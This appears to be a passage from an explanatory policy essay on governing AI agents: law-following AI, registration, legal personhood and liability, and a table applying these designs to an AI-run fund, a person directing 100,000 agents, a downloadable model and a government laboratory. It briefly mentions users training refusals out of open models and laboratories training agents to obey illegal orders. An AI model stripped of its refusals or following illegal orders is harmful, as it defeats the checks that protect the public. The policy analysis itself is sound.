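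The content of the law matters too. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to align AI with the law because, in a republic, laws have more legitimacy than values that a few developers choose. That argument does not apply in a dictatorship, where an AI system that followed the law would enforce the dictator's decrees, perhaps more reliably than any human official.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

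These duties would not make an AI agent a legal person. A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, and the idea goes back at least to the Roman Republic, where towns could own property in their own name.

Hadfield sees a reasonable chance that markets will need AI agents to have this status, for the same reasons that companies were given it. Tracing every transaction back to the individuals behind it is expensive, and it can seem unfair to hold one person responsible for what another unforeseeably did. If an agent had its own assets or insurance, a supplier could sue the agent directly. List also thinks that AI systems might, under certain conditions, qualify for limited rights and legal personhood, as companies do.

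Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that, in a speech to AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV rejected the idea of treating AI agents as persons. He said that machines don't feel joy or pain or know from within what responsibility means. He also warned that legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaves people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

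Companies feel nothing and are legal persons anyway, so the remark about joy and pain does not settle the legal question. The warning about responsibility is more serious. Suppose a firm turns an AI system into a legal person, gives it $10,000 and collects $3 million in profits from its work. If the system then causes $2 million of damage, its victims can recover only the $10,000, or half a cent for every dollar they lost. Companies can already use subsidiaries to limit their liability in this way, though courts sometimes make the owner pay.

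A legislature could require the AI system to carry $2 million of insurance, or it could keep the owner liable along with the system. Requiring only insurance would protect victims but leave the owner with less reason to supervise the system. Keeping the owner liable would meet the pope's objection but remove much of the reason for making the system a legal person. Legislators who only want to make AI agents easier to sue could get most of the benefit from a register that names someone who must pay damages.

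Rights also work badly for something that its owner can copy. If every legal person could give $1,000 to a political candidate, a million copies of an AI system with legal personhood could give $1 billion. A law could avoid this by allowing AI systems only to own property and make contracts. O'Keefe and colleagues, who take no position on personhood, suspect that such a restriction might not last, because people may be strongly tempted to grant AI agents rights once the agents matter enough in the economy. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for beings with duties and no rights is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model. List accepts that there might be a moral case for giving AI systems more than limited rights if they ever became conscious, though he considers this very hypothetical.

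### Four cases

The designs give different results when applied to the same holders. In the table, the last column combines Hadfield's registration with law-following AI.

| | One prohibition | Rules by activity | Tracing to a person or company | Duties on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fund run by AI with no human manager | Irrelevant unless the AI is superintelligent | Trading rules apply as they do to any fund | Some company must agree to answer for it | Brokers can refuse an unregistered agent |
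| One person who directs 100,000 agents | Depends on whether the agents count as one system | Misses harm that arises only from the total | Effective if the person can pay | Agents refuse illegal orders but not lawful ones |
| A model that anyone can download | Can prevent its release but cannot recall it | Applies to users, if anyone can find them | The developer is easy to find, but users may not be | Users can train the refusals away |
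| A government laboratory | Officials would have to prosecute their colleagues | The government may exempt itself | Immunity may protect the state | Useful if outsiders can test the AI |

The fund is the easiest case. Suppose it has $2 billion and an AI system makes every trade. Rules against manipulating prices can apply to it as they do to funds with human managers, and a regulator can limit how much it borrows. The fund also has money to compensate anyone it harms, so legal personhood would be less dangerous here than almost anywhere else. The main weakness of these rules appears when 50 funds use the same model, because all of them might sell on the same morning and cause a crash, even though none was especially large or broke any rule. The regulator would need to know which model each fund used, which a register of agents could record.

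The person with 100,000 agents is harder to deal with, because each agent may be doing nothing wrong. If every agent sent ten polite messages a day to voters, voters would receive a million a day. A law-following agent would have no reason to refuse, and a limit on messages would work only if it applied to the person's total rather than to each agent. A register would show that all the agents belonged to one person. Anyone with a very large number of agents could then be required to explain what they were for.

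None of the designs works well once people have downloaded a dangerous model. A court could dissolve the company that released it and order every data centre to delete it, but copies would remain on private computers. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads such a model for its own use should have to check that it is registered. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest penalties for knowingly possessing an agent that does not follow the law, and technical barriers to keep such agents off large computing systems. These measures would limit how many copies an offender could run. But if a single copy is dangerous enough, the law has to apply before release, which also delays harmless open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would object that distributing superintelligent AI widely is the best protection against it. Gizmodo contrasts this view with the proposed ban.

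Ordinary sanctions have the least effect on a government laboratory. A fine would only move money from one public account to another, and no court would dissolve the state. The prosecutor who could charge the laboratory's director may work for the same president. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues are most enthusiastic about law-following AI in government. An agent that refused an illegal order to spy on a judge would take the place of the civil servant who might once have refused it. But a laboratory that trains its own agents can train them to obey illegal orders, so inspectors who answer to the courts or the legislature would have to test the systems it uses.

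The argument for equal treatment is useful when applied to a government laboratory, even though equal penalties would achieve nothing there. If the reason for a limit is unchecked power to do great harm, a government should not be exempt merely because it writes the law. It can argue that elections and courts already check its power, but that argument is weak for a laboratory whose work is secret from voters and judges.
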